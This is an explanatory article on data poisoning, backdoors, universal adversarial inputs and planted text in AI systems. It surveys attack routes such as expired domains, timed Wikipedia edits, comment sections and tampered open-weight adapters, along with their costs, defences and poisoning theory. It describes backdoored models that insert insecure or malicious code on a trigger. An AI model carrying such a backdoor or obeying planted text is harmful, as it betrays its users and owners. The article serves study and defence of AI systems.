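# Poisoned Data and Adversarial Inputs That Make Whole Classes of AI Tasks Unsafe

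## What it means to make a class of tasks unsafe

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data. In many textbook cases, the attack causes a single error, such as when someone alters a few pixels in a photograph and an image classifier gives it the wrong label. But with some attacks, a batch of altered training documents, one string of text or one printed pattern can make a system fail on many different tasks, or leave its owner unable to tell which tasks are still safe. The owner can then no longer rely on the system in part of its *operating space*, the range of tasks and inputs on which the owner means to use it.

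The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a vocabulary for the field, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attacker acts, the attacker's goal, what they can control, and how much they know about the target.

### Training, use, and where an attacker gets in

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. During training, a program runs examples through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce its errors. For an image classifier, the examples are pictures with labels. For a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, developers begin with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the open web. They then fine-tune it on a smaller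 set of good answers, and often train it further on human ratings of its replies.

The model is then put to use, or deployed. Its weights normally stay fixed while it receives new inputs. A chatbot's input usually includes standing instructions from the developer as well as the user's question, and it may include documents, web pages or the output of other software that the application fetched.

During training, an attacker might control some of the data, the labels, the weights or the training code. During use, the attacker controls an input or something that will become part of one. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), an early policy paper, makes the same distinction between "poisoning attacks" and "input attacks".

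Models are vulnerable both in training and in use because of how they are built. Developers scrape training data from so many places that, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, usually no single party controls all the data in a given foundation model (a general-purpose model on which other firms build their products). A flaw that enters the model this way can spread to a wide range of those products. In use, language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so a sentence in a text they are given to read can work as a command. Databases have had a similar flaw for decades, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command.

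The two stages can also overlap. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, releases new versions of its autocomplete model throughout the day and trains on which suggestions users accept or reject. An ordinary user of such a system has some influence on training, though presumably very little.

### The attacks and their names

*Data poisoning* means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. If the attacker only wants to make the model worse in general, the poisoning is *untargeted*. NIST calls this availability poisoning.

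A *backdoor* is a behaviour that a model learns in training and that appears only when a *trigger* is present, such as a word, a visual pattern, a topic or a circumstance. In the earliest case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels on those images. The trained classifier then gave the attacker's chosen label to any image with the patch.

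A *universal input* is a single perturbation or string that causes failure on many different inputs, and it requires no tampering with training. An ordinary adversarial example is computed for one picture, but to make a universal one, the attacker optimises over a sample of pictures until the same faint noise makes the model fail on most of them. The textual version is a prefix or suffix that gets a language model to comply regardless of the rest of the request.

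*Planted text* is text that an attacker puts where a model will read it during use, such as a web page or an email, to change what the model does. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the system, and the person harmed is often its legitimate user.

An *adversarial patch* is a printed or displayed pattern that makes a vision system fail when the pattern is in view. NIST's glossary has no entry for the term, but the taxonomy covers such patterns under "physically realizable attacks". Its examples include printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers on road signs.

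These names overlap. For example, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a universal adversarial patch, which is both a patch and a universal input. It breaks the match between what a model extracts from an image and what it extracts from text.

NIST also classifies attacks by the attacker's goal. An attacker may want to deny people reliable service (an availability breakdown), make the system produce outputs that suit the attacker (an integrity violation), extract private information, or get around the owner's restrictions on use. Untargeted poisoning falls under availability because it degrades the model on everything. A backdoor falls mainly under integrity because it affects only a small set of inputs.

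That classification is sensible for describing attacks, but it leaves out how an integrity violation can lead to a loss of availability, which matters to anyone deciding whether to keep a system running. An owner who learns of a backdoor and cannot find it may well switch the system off, making it unavailable for many inputs when the attack affected only a few.

### The unsafe region

To compare attacks on this score one needs a measure of how much use each of them spoils. Let *t* stand for a task in the operating space, and let *p(t)* be the chance of harmful failure on that task under attack. Let *τ* be the tolerance, the highest chance of such a failure that the user can accept. The *unsafe region* is then

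U = { t : p(t) > τ }

and if *w(t)* is the share of real use that goes to task *t*, with all the shares adding up to 1, the *breadth* of the unsafe region is the sum of *w(t)* over every task in U. A breadth of 0.3 means that three in ten real requests fall on tasks where the user should not accept the risk.

The chance *p(t)* is conditional on an attack, so an ordinary error rate is little help in estimating it. It also depends on the attacker's assumed abilities. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical finding that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will bring it out. An attacker with no limits could therefore push almost every task into the unsafe region, and the definition would stop being useful. So any figure for breadth has to be given with the attacker's abilities, such as being able to edit one web page or get a few hundred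 documents into the training set.

The user has to set the tolerance. NIST declines to recommend one because, it says, acceptable risk depends heavily on context. A failure rate that nobody would notice in a film recommender is intolerable in software that checks drug doses, so the same attack on the same model can produce a large unsafe region for one user and none for another. Breadth is a count of requests and doesn't reflect how bad each failure would be, so users can account for severity only through the tolerance, by setting it lower for dangerous tasks.

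A useful division of tasks follows what the system's owner can do, such as turning off one feature or sending one type of request to a human. Treating everything a chatbot does as one task is too coarse, because the average hides the failures a backdoor causes. The division is too fine if every possible input is its own task. The unsafe region of a reliable backdoor is then exactly the set of inputs that contain the trigger, which is correct but doesn't help an owner who doesn't know the trigger.

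### Failure and loss of assurance

A class of tasks can become unsafe because the model actually fails across it. In early attacks on spam filters, attackers fed the filter "spam" messages stuffed with words from legitimate mail, and the filter began blocking legitimate mail. According to Vassilev and colleagues, standard performance measures usually reveal this kind of attack, called availability poisoning, because they drop so far. The owner then knows roughly what is broken.

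A class of tasks can also become unsafe through loss of assurance. The model fails rarely and on only a few tasks, but the owner cannot tell which ones, so they cannot rely on it for any task that might be affected. Mines and booby-traps similarly make people avoid a whole area, even when most of the ground is safe to walk on.

Let *u(t)* be the highest value of *p(t)* that the owner's evidence does not rule out. The *untrusted region* is every task where *u(t)* is greater than *τ*. As long as the evidence is sound, *u(t)* is never lower than *p(t)*, so the untrusted region contains the whole unsafe region and can be many times its size. It can also grow without any failures, because credible news that somebody tampered with a data source raises *u(t)* for every task the model might have learned from that source, whether or not the tampering had any effect.

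Organisations can often audit open-source software for hidden flaws by reading the code. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights in the same way. They would then have to rely on testing, which can miss rare faults.

### A coding assistant with 400 million requests a day

A hypothetical assistant completes code as programmers type. It handles over 400 million requests per day, the figure Cursor gives for its own autocomplete model. Everything else in the example is invented.

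Suppose the requests divide evenly into 10,000 kinds, each a combination of a programming job and the software library involved, so that each kind gets 40,000 requests a day. An attacker has planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data, and the assistant always suggests insecure code when a certain feature appears in the programmer's file. The feature appears in only one kind of request, and in one out of a hundred requests of that kind. The assistant makes no other mistakes. The owner tolerates one insecure suggestion in 10,000.

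Now the owner discovers that one training data source contained poisoned database code. They do not know the trigger. Of the 10,000 kinds of request, 2,000 involve databases.

| | Unsafe region | Untrusted region | Whole assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of request | 1 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Requests a day | 40,000 | 80 million | 400 million |
| Share of use | 0.01% | 20% | 100% |
| Insecure suggestions a day | 400 | 400 | 400 |
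| Failure rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The assistant fails once in a million requests, and its owner has lost confidence in a fifth of its work.

The owner could try to show by testing that each kind of request is safe. If a random sample of *n* requests of one kind produces no failures, the owner can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate for that kind is below about 3/*n*. Clearing one kind to the tolerance of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 checked suggestions, and clearing all 2,000 kinds takes 60 million. At a minute each, that is a million hours of work, or about 500 people working for a year. Automatic checkers would reduce the work, but only for flaws they can detect.

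Finding this particular backdoor takes far fewer checks. About 95% of the time, 300 random requests of the affected kind would turn up at least one insecure suggestion, so 600,000 checks across the database work would probably catch it. But the owner cannot know in advance that the failure rate is as high as 1 in 100, and finding one backdoor would not rule out others.

The example also understates the owner's problem, because its trigger appears in ordinary files. An attacker could choose one that never does and supply it later in a file that the victim opens. NIST's glossary lists rarity in normal operation as a condition for this kind of attack to be effective. Sixty million clean results on ordinary requests would then give no information about *p(t)*, the chance of failure when the attacker supplies the trigger.

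Taken as a whole, the database work fails once in 200,000 requests, twenty times better than the owner's own tolerance, which is a fair argument for keeping it running. But the owner cannot see that figure, and the 400 bad suggestions differ from 400 random slips because they share a flaw that the attacker knows and can look for in finished software. Still, few owners would turn off a fifth of a popular product over this, and it is not obvious that they should. They are more likely to have a human review the database code. That response has a weakness too, since Vassilev and colleagues mention research suggesting that engineers who rely too heavily on coding assistants may produce less secure code.

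### Breadth, cost and concealment

Three properties determine how concerning an attack of this kind is. The first is breadth. It helps to state the breadth of the unsafe region and the untrusted region separately, since in the example one was 2,000 times as large as the other.

The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker must spend, control and know. NIST's categories of capability and knowledge in effect list these requirements. A *white-box* attack requires full knowledge of the model, while a *black-box* attack requires little more than the ability to send it queries. Planting text can require only control of a page that the model will read. In NIST's account of predictive systems, backdoors are the only attacks that require control of both the training data and the later input. But as few as 250 documents have been enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, and if the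 trigger occurs naturally, the attacker doesn't need to control the later input. Comiter priced an attack on a city's self-driving cars at $1.50 worth of tape for the stop signs, but the resulting gridlock was a hypothetical scenario, and nobody had measured its breadth.

Concealment is how well the attack escapes notice before and after it takes effect. Attackers usually have to give something up to achieve it. Filters that clean training data work better when the attacker controls a large share of it, so Vassilev and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well a poisoning attack succeeds and how easy the poison is to detect. Poisoned examples that keep their original labels are harder to spot, but the attacker typically needs more of them. Attackers have more ways to hide in systems that take in both images and text. Li and colleagues note that signals which look harmless separately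 can trigger harmful behaviour in combination, so a check on each input alone may pass both.

How much an attacker wants to conceal depends on their goal. An attacker who wants insecure code in other people's products needs the assistant's owner to suspect nothing, but one who wants the owner to stop using the assistant for database work needs the owner to know that a backdoor exists and be unable to find it.

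## How poisoned data reaches a model, and what it costs

Most research on data poisoning assumes that the attacker can already edit the training data, and measures the resulting damage. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker could gain that ability. Someone who puts a poisoned page online usually doesn't know whether any developer will collect it. The researchers found two ways to ensure that poisoned data is collected, and calculated the cost of one of them.

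### Expired domains

Because of copyright, privacy and storage costs, the maintainers of many large image datasets publish only an index of web addresses and captions, and anyone training on the dataset has to download the pictures themselves. LAION-400M, released in 2021, is an index of about 408 million images. The pictures at those addresses can change after the index is published. Carlini and colleagues use the term *split-view poisoning* for attacks that exploit this, because the maintainer saw one picture and the person training a model gets another.

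When a domain's owner stops paying for it, an attacker can buy it and serve anything from the old addresses, without breaking into a system. In 2022, 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M were on expired domains. At July 2023 prices, an attacker who bought the domains with the most images per dollar first could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset, or about 41,000 images, for less than $60 a year. New datasets have the same weakness, because they take so long to compile that some domains expire before release. On the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought control of about 0.1% of it.

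The purchase would be worthless if nobody still downloaded these datasets. To find out, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset they studied and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. (Their own server only returned a "not found" error.)

Someone who buys a domain controls the pictures it hosts but not their captions in the dataset, so the researchers tested whether replacing pictures alone could poison a model. In a local copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images whose captions suited their purpose, then trained a model on the result. Those images made up 0.00025% of the dataset, and the domains hosting them would have cost up to $1,000. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time. A second version, meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as obscene,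 worked more than 90% of the time. Both attacks targeted particular pictures, so they provide little evidence of how broadly poisoning can affect a model.

The remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash with each address. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets, including LAION-400M, began publishing hashes, and the most popular download tool added an option to check them. Checking hashes stops the attack completely, but it discards many good images. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those still matched their hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, presumably mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded them. A hash that tolerates such changes would keep those images, but an attacker can craft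 a poisoned image that passes the check.

Despite this advice, three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper came without hashes. Researchers still rebuild datasets from lists of addresses in 2026. *Theia* (2026) describes a program that collected 100,000 disaster photographs this way, trying another address whenever a link was dead. The program checks that each file has arrived whole, but this would not reveal that a domain's new owner had swapped the picture.

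### Edits timed for a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and instead offers developers regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. An attacker who edits an article just before the snapshot program copies it can get the bad version into the snapshot, where it stays even if a volunteer soon reverts the live page. Carlini and colleagues call this *frontrunning*. The timing matters because volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random time is unlikely to end up in anyone's training data. The program works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so the researchers could predict from earlier snapshots when it would reach a given article, in most cases to within about 30 minutes.

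Without editing any articles, the researchers estimated from 18 months of edit records that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in this way. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

The 6.5% figure leaves out bans and limits on how fast one person can edit, so it shouldn't be taken as a forecast. According to the paper itself, these restrictions would probably stop anyone from getting near that figure. The attack is much more plausible against a few chosen articles, where the attacker can also try again at the next snapshot.

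Carlini and colleagues suggested snapshotting Wikipedia articles in random order. They estimated that this would protect 89.5% of the articles if the process were spread over 24 hours. They also suggested holding each snapshot for a day so that corrections from trusted moderators could be added. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability.

### Comments on other people's pages

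Wikipedia is only a small part of the data used to train language models, making up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines how attackers could add text to the rest of the web through comment sections, which let people post on pages they don't own. An attacker with automated accounts could post in a great many of them.

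Most of those comments would never reach a model, because developers filter what they crawl. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that one would get through as a product of three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. They swapped poisoned text into saved copies of those pages and ran the copies through the software that prepared Dolma 3. The text survived extraction 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for layout, language and quality. The product of these three rates is 0.13%.

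At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents through, which can be enough for a backdoor. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker could skip them and post only about 6,300 comments. Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's entire share of Dolma 3, but to reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every page that allows comments.

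Graf and colleagues simulated all of this and posted nothing on live sites, so the estimate doesn't account for comments that moderators or spam filters would have removed. It also covers only one developer's filters. The same method ruled out advertisements as a route, because the copy of a page that Common Crawl saves doesn't include the text of automated ads.

To test the poison's effect, Graf and colleagues trained language models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The poison consisted of short exchanges favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. It made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. The researchers then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's preferred company than to the same statement with the names swapped. They tested the base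 model after pre-training, then fine-tuned it on instruction data that contained no poison (instruction tuning) and tested it again.

Models trained without poison preferred the attacker's company between 51% and 57% of the time. The table shows the increase over that baseline in percentage points.

| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% poison | Base model, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison |
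|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The base models shifted by about 20 points at the highest poison rate, whatever their size, but the larger ones shifted more at the lowest rate. One likely reason is that larger models trained on more text. The largest trained on about 20 times as much as the smallest, so the same poison rate exposed it to about 20 times as much poisoned text.

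Tuning then removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining shift in those two was only one to three points, which is weak evidence on a test with 20 questions for each pair of companies. If the trend continues, an attacker who wants to change a commercial chatbot's opinions will gain little by poisoning comment sections. But 1.3 billion parameters is tiny by current standards, and results for a mild preference may not apply to backdoors, which ordinary tuning may never activate.

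### Contractors and ready-made models

Poisoned data added during fine-tuning doesn't have to be picked up by a crawler or pass a web filter, and there may be little clean training afterward to undo its effects. Developers pay contractors to write sample answers and rate a model's replies, so a dishonest contractor could put poisoned text straight into the training set. It is unclear how many bad examples an attack would need.

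An experiment from July 2026 suggests that very few poisoned examples can be enough. Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for a software security company, fine-tuned an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). She first trained it to switch JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to, then tried to add a backdoor. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, ten poisoned examples were enough for the model to reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine, though the article gives no success rate. The process took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones.

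The figures are plausible, since an earlier demonstration, *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, needed fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on a single graphics chip. But Paxton-Fear ran the whole fine-tuning herself, whereas a contractor's ten examples would be mixed with thousands written by other people, and a reviewer might read them.

Her experiment more closely matches another route, in which the attacker poisons a finished model and offers it for download. Many people share only an adapter, a small file of changes to the weights of a well-known model. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) backdoored an adapter by poisoning a small fraction of its training examples, without hurting its ordinary performance. The model was a classifier meant to catch planted text, so the victim would have relied on it for protection. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes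 Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher did something similar to five open-weight models. They inserted malicious code whenever he asked for a change to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but behaved normally on every other task he tried. An attacker with access to the weights may not need poisoned data. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports that a Microsoft researcher planted a backdoor by editing a few of a model's neurons.

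How much this matters depends on whether anyone would use the poisoned copy. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that backdoors in a model's weights can't be reliably detected, so users need to know where a model came from. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that a malicious fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, and that anyone who sticks to the original release is unaffected. A LessWrong post, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, goes further, arguing that a model poisoned by cheap fine-tuning is unlikely to go into production.

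The reply holds for users who check the hash, but plenty of software fetches models by name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an attacker can take over a model's name on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, after its owner deletes or transfers the model. Catalogues run by Microsoft and Google, along with thousands of open-source projects, could then fetch the attacker's files. This works like the expired-domain attack, except that the attacker replaces a model instead of a picture. Checking the hash would stop it but wouldn't show that the original release was clean.

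### What has happened outside the laboratory

There is far more evidence that people publish poisoned or misleading material than that any of it has changed a model.

Carlini and colleagues checked whether somebody had already carried out the expired-domain attack by searching two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. The one match belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in any widely used open-source model. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count of 400 models with malicious code among more than a million on Hugging Face, but that count covers ordinary malware packed into the files and doesn't measure what the models had learned.

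The best-known possible case of a real poisoning campaign is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin articles in dozens of languages. The sites attract few human readers, which has led some researchers to suspect that they are mainly meant to influence language models. Chatbots have repeated the network's claims, but many chatbots now search the web before they answer, and they can repeat a Pravda article they find there without having trained on it. That would be a case of planted text, and removing the site from the search results would fix it.

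To show that the network had poisoned a model, somebody would have to find its articles in the training data, after filtering, and then compare the model with one trained without them. Even a chatbot that repeats a claim with search switched off may have learned it elsewhere, since much of what the network publishes comes from Russian state media and Telegram channels. Experiments by Graf and colleagues make it plausible that such material could influence a base model. When they had a language model rewrite the training text, as some developers now do, about two-thirds of the misleading claims kept their meaning, while cruder kinds of poison disappeared. But their tuning removed much of the effect, so it would be unwise to assume that the network has changed the chatbots people use.

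### What each side pays

The attacker's expenses and effort are hard to compare with the owner's because some figures are prices, some are amounts of work, and several are estimates.

| Route | Attacker | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Expired domains | Under $60 a year for 0.01% of LAION-400M (2023 prices) | Hash checks reject 62% of the surviving images in an older dataset (measured) |
| Timed edits | Up to 6.5% of English Wikipedia within reach (estimate) | A one-day delay to each snapshot (proposal) |
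| Comments | About 190,000 pages to try for 250 documents (estimate) | Nine hours on four servers to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model again (approximate running time) |
| Poisoned open-weight model | Under $100 and about an hour (press report) | No reliable test for a backdoor (Semgrep's view) |

The figures for the attacker's costs are too low in one respect, because they mostly cover preparing the poison or putting it in place. The $60 buys 41,000 images whose captions may not be useful, and the $100 buys a poisoned model that nobody has downloaded yet.

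Inspecting the data would cost the owner far more than that. At one image per second, a person would need about 113,000 hours, or 57 years of full-time work, to look through LAION-400M, and would still miss any poison too subtle to see.

Retraining a small model is cheap. Assuming eight chips per server and $3 per chip-hour, the run in the table would cost under $900. The largest commercial models take many thousands of times as much computation, so retraining one would cost at least millions of dollars on the same assumptions. Retraining helps only if the owner has found the poison and removed it from the data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) points out that the cost of training pushes people to share and reuse models, so an attacker who compromises one popular model reaches everyone who builds on it.

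An attacker who only wants the owner to lose confidence in a model could buy a few hundred expired domains, wait a year and announce what they had done. Domain records would support at least part of the claim. An owner who had kept hashes of the original pictures could check the training set in an afternoon. Without hashes, the owner would have to spend 57 years looking through the pictures or retrain the model.

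## Poisoning that degrades a whole model or subject

Untargeted poisoning, the broadest kind of data poisoning, aims to degrade a whole model, but an attacker can also confine the damage to a single subject, such as medicine or pictures of dogs. Some people poison their own data so that anyone who trains on it without permission gets a worse model.

### Choosing the most damaging data

An attacker with a limited amount of poison wants the trained model to do as badly as possible on clean tasks. The developer trains the model to do as well as possible on all the data, including the poison. This makes a two-level optimisation problem, with the developer's problem inside the attacker's:

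choose P to maximise L_clean(θ_P)

where θ_P is the θ that minimises (1 − ε) · L_honest(θ) + ε · L_P(θ)

P is the poison, ε is the poison rate and θ is the model's weights. Each L is a loss, a measure of how wrong the model is: L_honest on the honest training data, L_P on the poison and L_clean on clean test tasks.

A courier firm might use a single number to predict how late a parcel will be. If the firm trains on squared error, the best number is the average of its records. Genuine parcels are on time on average, so the prediction should be 0. The firm's form accepts any arrival up to 300 minutes early or late. An attacker who controls one record in 1,000 (ε = 0.1%) does the most damage by entering the maximum, which moves the average by 0.001 × 300 = 0.3 minutes. This raises the mean squared error on genuine parcels by 0.3², or 0.09. Doubling the fake records to two in 1,000 moves the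 prediction by 0.6 minutes and quadruples the added error to 0.36.

The attacker's task is easy here because each record's effect is obvious. With a large language model, though, properly comparing two batches of poison would require training the model twice. Researchers who study pre-training therefore often use unoptimised poison, and a determined attacker could presumably do more damage than they measure.

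### How damage grows with the poison rate

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much a language model's general quality falls as the poison rate rises. They trained models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on 8.7 to 39.9 billion tokens of web text. For each poisoned model, they trained a clean one with the same design and number of tokens, then tested both on clean text.

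Their measure was perplexity, which reflects how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as unsure as if it had to pick among ten equally likely tokens. The damage is the relative increase:

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

They found that the damage Δ roughly follows a power law in the poison rate ε, Δ ≈ C · ε^a, where C and a are constants fitted to the results. The exponent a matters most to an attacker with little poison, because it determines how fast the damage shrinks as the poison rate falls.

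In the courier example, a is 2. Halder and colleagues prove that a is also 2 for any model whose loss is smooth and which has trained all the way to the best weights for clean data. A smooth loss is flat at its minimum, so a small step away raises the loss in proportion to the square of the step. The poison moves the minimum by a distance proportional to ε, so the damage is proportional to ε².

The fitted exponents were different, and they changed during training. The exponent a was close to 1 early on, then fell toward 0 in the smaller models and rose above 1 in the larger ones. An exponent of 1 is fairly easy to explain, since a model that stops training early isn't at a minimum of the loss, and a small shift can raise the loss in proportion to ε. The poisoned models were also trained on slightly less clean text than the clean models, which would have a similar effect, but a fractional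 exponent is harder to explain.

Halder and colleagues' proposed explanation depends on rare, extreme examples. Suppose the courier firm defends itself by capping every record at 60 minutes early or late, so a fake record moves the average only a fifth as far. If honest parcels are never more than an hour late, the cap does no harm. But if a few honest parcels arrive days late, the cap understates their delays and makes the prediction too optimistic. An attacker can push the prediction further in that direction by reporting early arrivals.

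Data with many such extremes is called heavy-tailed. Say the share of parcels more than x minutes late falls off as x^(−q), with q greater than 1, and let k be the cap. Leaving out constants, the cap causes an error of about k^(−(q−1)) and the poison causes an error of about ε · k. The total is smallest when the two are about equal, at k ≈ ε^(−1/q). Squaring the error gives

Δ ≈ ε^(2 − 2/q)

The exponent is 1 when q = 2 and 1.5 when q = 4, and it returns to 2 as extremes become very rare. The damage shrinks more slowly than ε² because the firm can set a higher cap when there is less poison, and a higher cap gives each fake record more influence.

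Halder and colleagues argue that the length of training acts as the cap for a language model, although nobody caps its data this way. Training quickly adjusts the combinations of weights that strongly affect the loss, and adjusts others very slowly. In a longer run, the model learns more of the rare honest material, but the poison also has more time to change the slowly adjusted combinations.

They present this as a plausible mechanism that needs several unproven assumptions, including that training happens to stop around the time the two effects balance. They also measured how heavy the tail is in a 168-million-parameter model. With that measurement, the simplest version of their formula gives an exponent of about 1.14. This is a prediction rather than a fit, and the formula is meant for larger models than the one they measured.

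There is also a duller possibility. At any fixed length of training, their equation for the damage is a sum of terms proportional to ε and to ε². Over a limited range of poison rates, such a sum can easily pass for a power between 1 and 2. (It wouldn't explain the exponents below 1 in the smaller models.)

As an invented example of what the exponent means, suppose that 10% poison raises perplexity by 10%. The other figures follow from that assumption.

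| Exponent | Rise in perplexity at ε = 0.1% | Poison rate needed for a 1% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (smooth loss) | 0.001% | 3.2% |
| 1.14 (predicted from the measured tail) | 0.05% | 1.3% |
| 1 (early in training) | 0.1% | 1% |

With an exponent of 1.14, a poison rate of 0.1% does about 50 times as much damage as it would with an exponent of 2, but it still raises perplexity by only 0.05%. In a training set of a trillion tokens, that rate would require a billion tokens of poison.

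These experiments may understate the harm untargeted poison can do. The poison was chat replies made up of random characters or French translations, and nobody had optimised it. Each poisoned chat also contained the same trigger, so the model could learn to limit the bad behaviour to text with that trigger, as with a backdoor. Poison without a trigger might do more harm to the model's performance on clean text.

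### Damage to one subject

All of this assumes that the model has plenty of honest data to dilute the poison. Halder and colleagues also solved a simplified model in which every training example teaches one separate thing. When each thing has many honest examples, they dilute the poison and the exponent is 2 − 2/q, as before. When each has only a few, a single poisoned example can outweigh them, and the exponent becomes q/(q + 2). For q = 2, the exponent falls from 1 to 0.5, and their simulations matched both values. Under the assumptions in the table above, an exponent of 0.5 would mean that 0.1% poison raises perplexity by 1%, ten times as much as with an exponent of 1.

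An attacker can get a similar advantage by concentrating on one subject. If a subject makes up 0.1% of the training data, poison that makes up 0.001% of all the training data is about 1% of the data on that subject.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens, or one in 100,000, with medical misinformation. According to a later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

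An increase of 4.8% is modest, and because the prompts were designed to bring out harmful answers, it doesn't measure how often an ordinary patient would get bad advice. The unchanged benchmark scores are more worrying, because a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to suspect poisoning. An average score barely changes if few of the benchmark's questions touch on the poisoned claims. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a proposed framework for hospitals, concludes that benchmark performance can't be the main safety signal. It also argues that planted text is often the more pressing risk for tools that look up documents as they work.

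Some medical topics are more exposed to poisoning than others. Alber and colleagues counted how often medical terms appear in The Pile, the public collection of text they used. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, and the names of specific drugs were among the rarest. An attacker spreading a false claim about an obscure drug would therefore have far fewer accurate mentions to outweigh. Most mentions of medical terms came from PubMed, a database of medical research, which is presumably harder to poison than online comments.

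To catch harmful answers, Alber and colleagues checked the model's output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of known relationships between things like drugs and diseases. The check caught 91.9% of harmful answers, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 85.7%. These figures imply that about one in five warnings was a false alarm. The check needs a database of accepted facts, and few subjects have one as good as medicine's.

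Image generators have the same weakness. Nightshade, a tool that Shan, Ding and colleagues at the University of Chicago described in a 2024 paper, lets artists poison their own pictures before posting them. It changes a picture of a dog so slightly that a person still sees a dog, while a model extracts features closer to those of a cat. The picture keeps its "dog" caption, so a model trained on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when asked for dogs.

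Fewer than 100 poisoned pictures were enough to corrupt a concept in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator. That is very few compared with the model's training set, but any single concept appears in only a small share of the captions. The researchers were also continuing to train a finished model, so the poisoned pictures didn't have to outweigh all the original data at once.

The damage spread to related concepts. A model poisoned on "dog" also got worse at "puppy" and "husky", because it represents these words in similar ways. When the researchers poisoned many unrelated concepts at once, the model lost much of its general ability to produce sensible images. An attacker can degrade a whole image model one subject at a time, but needs a separate batch of poison for each.

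### Unlearnable examples

Nightshade is meant to make unlicensed training expensive enough that developers will pay for pictures instead. *Unlearnable examples*, which serve a similar purpose, are data that the owner has altered so that people can still use it but a model learns little of value from it. Researchers first made them for images in 2021. Early versions for text inserted words that revealed the right category, so a model learned that shortcut and nothing else. This method is of little use for open-ended answers, which have no categories.

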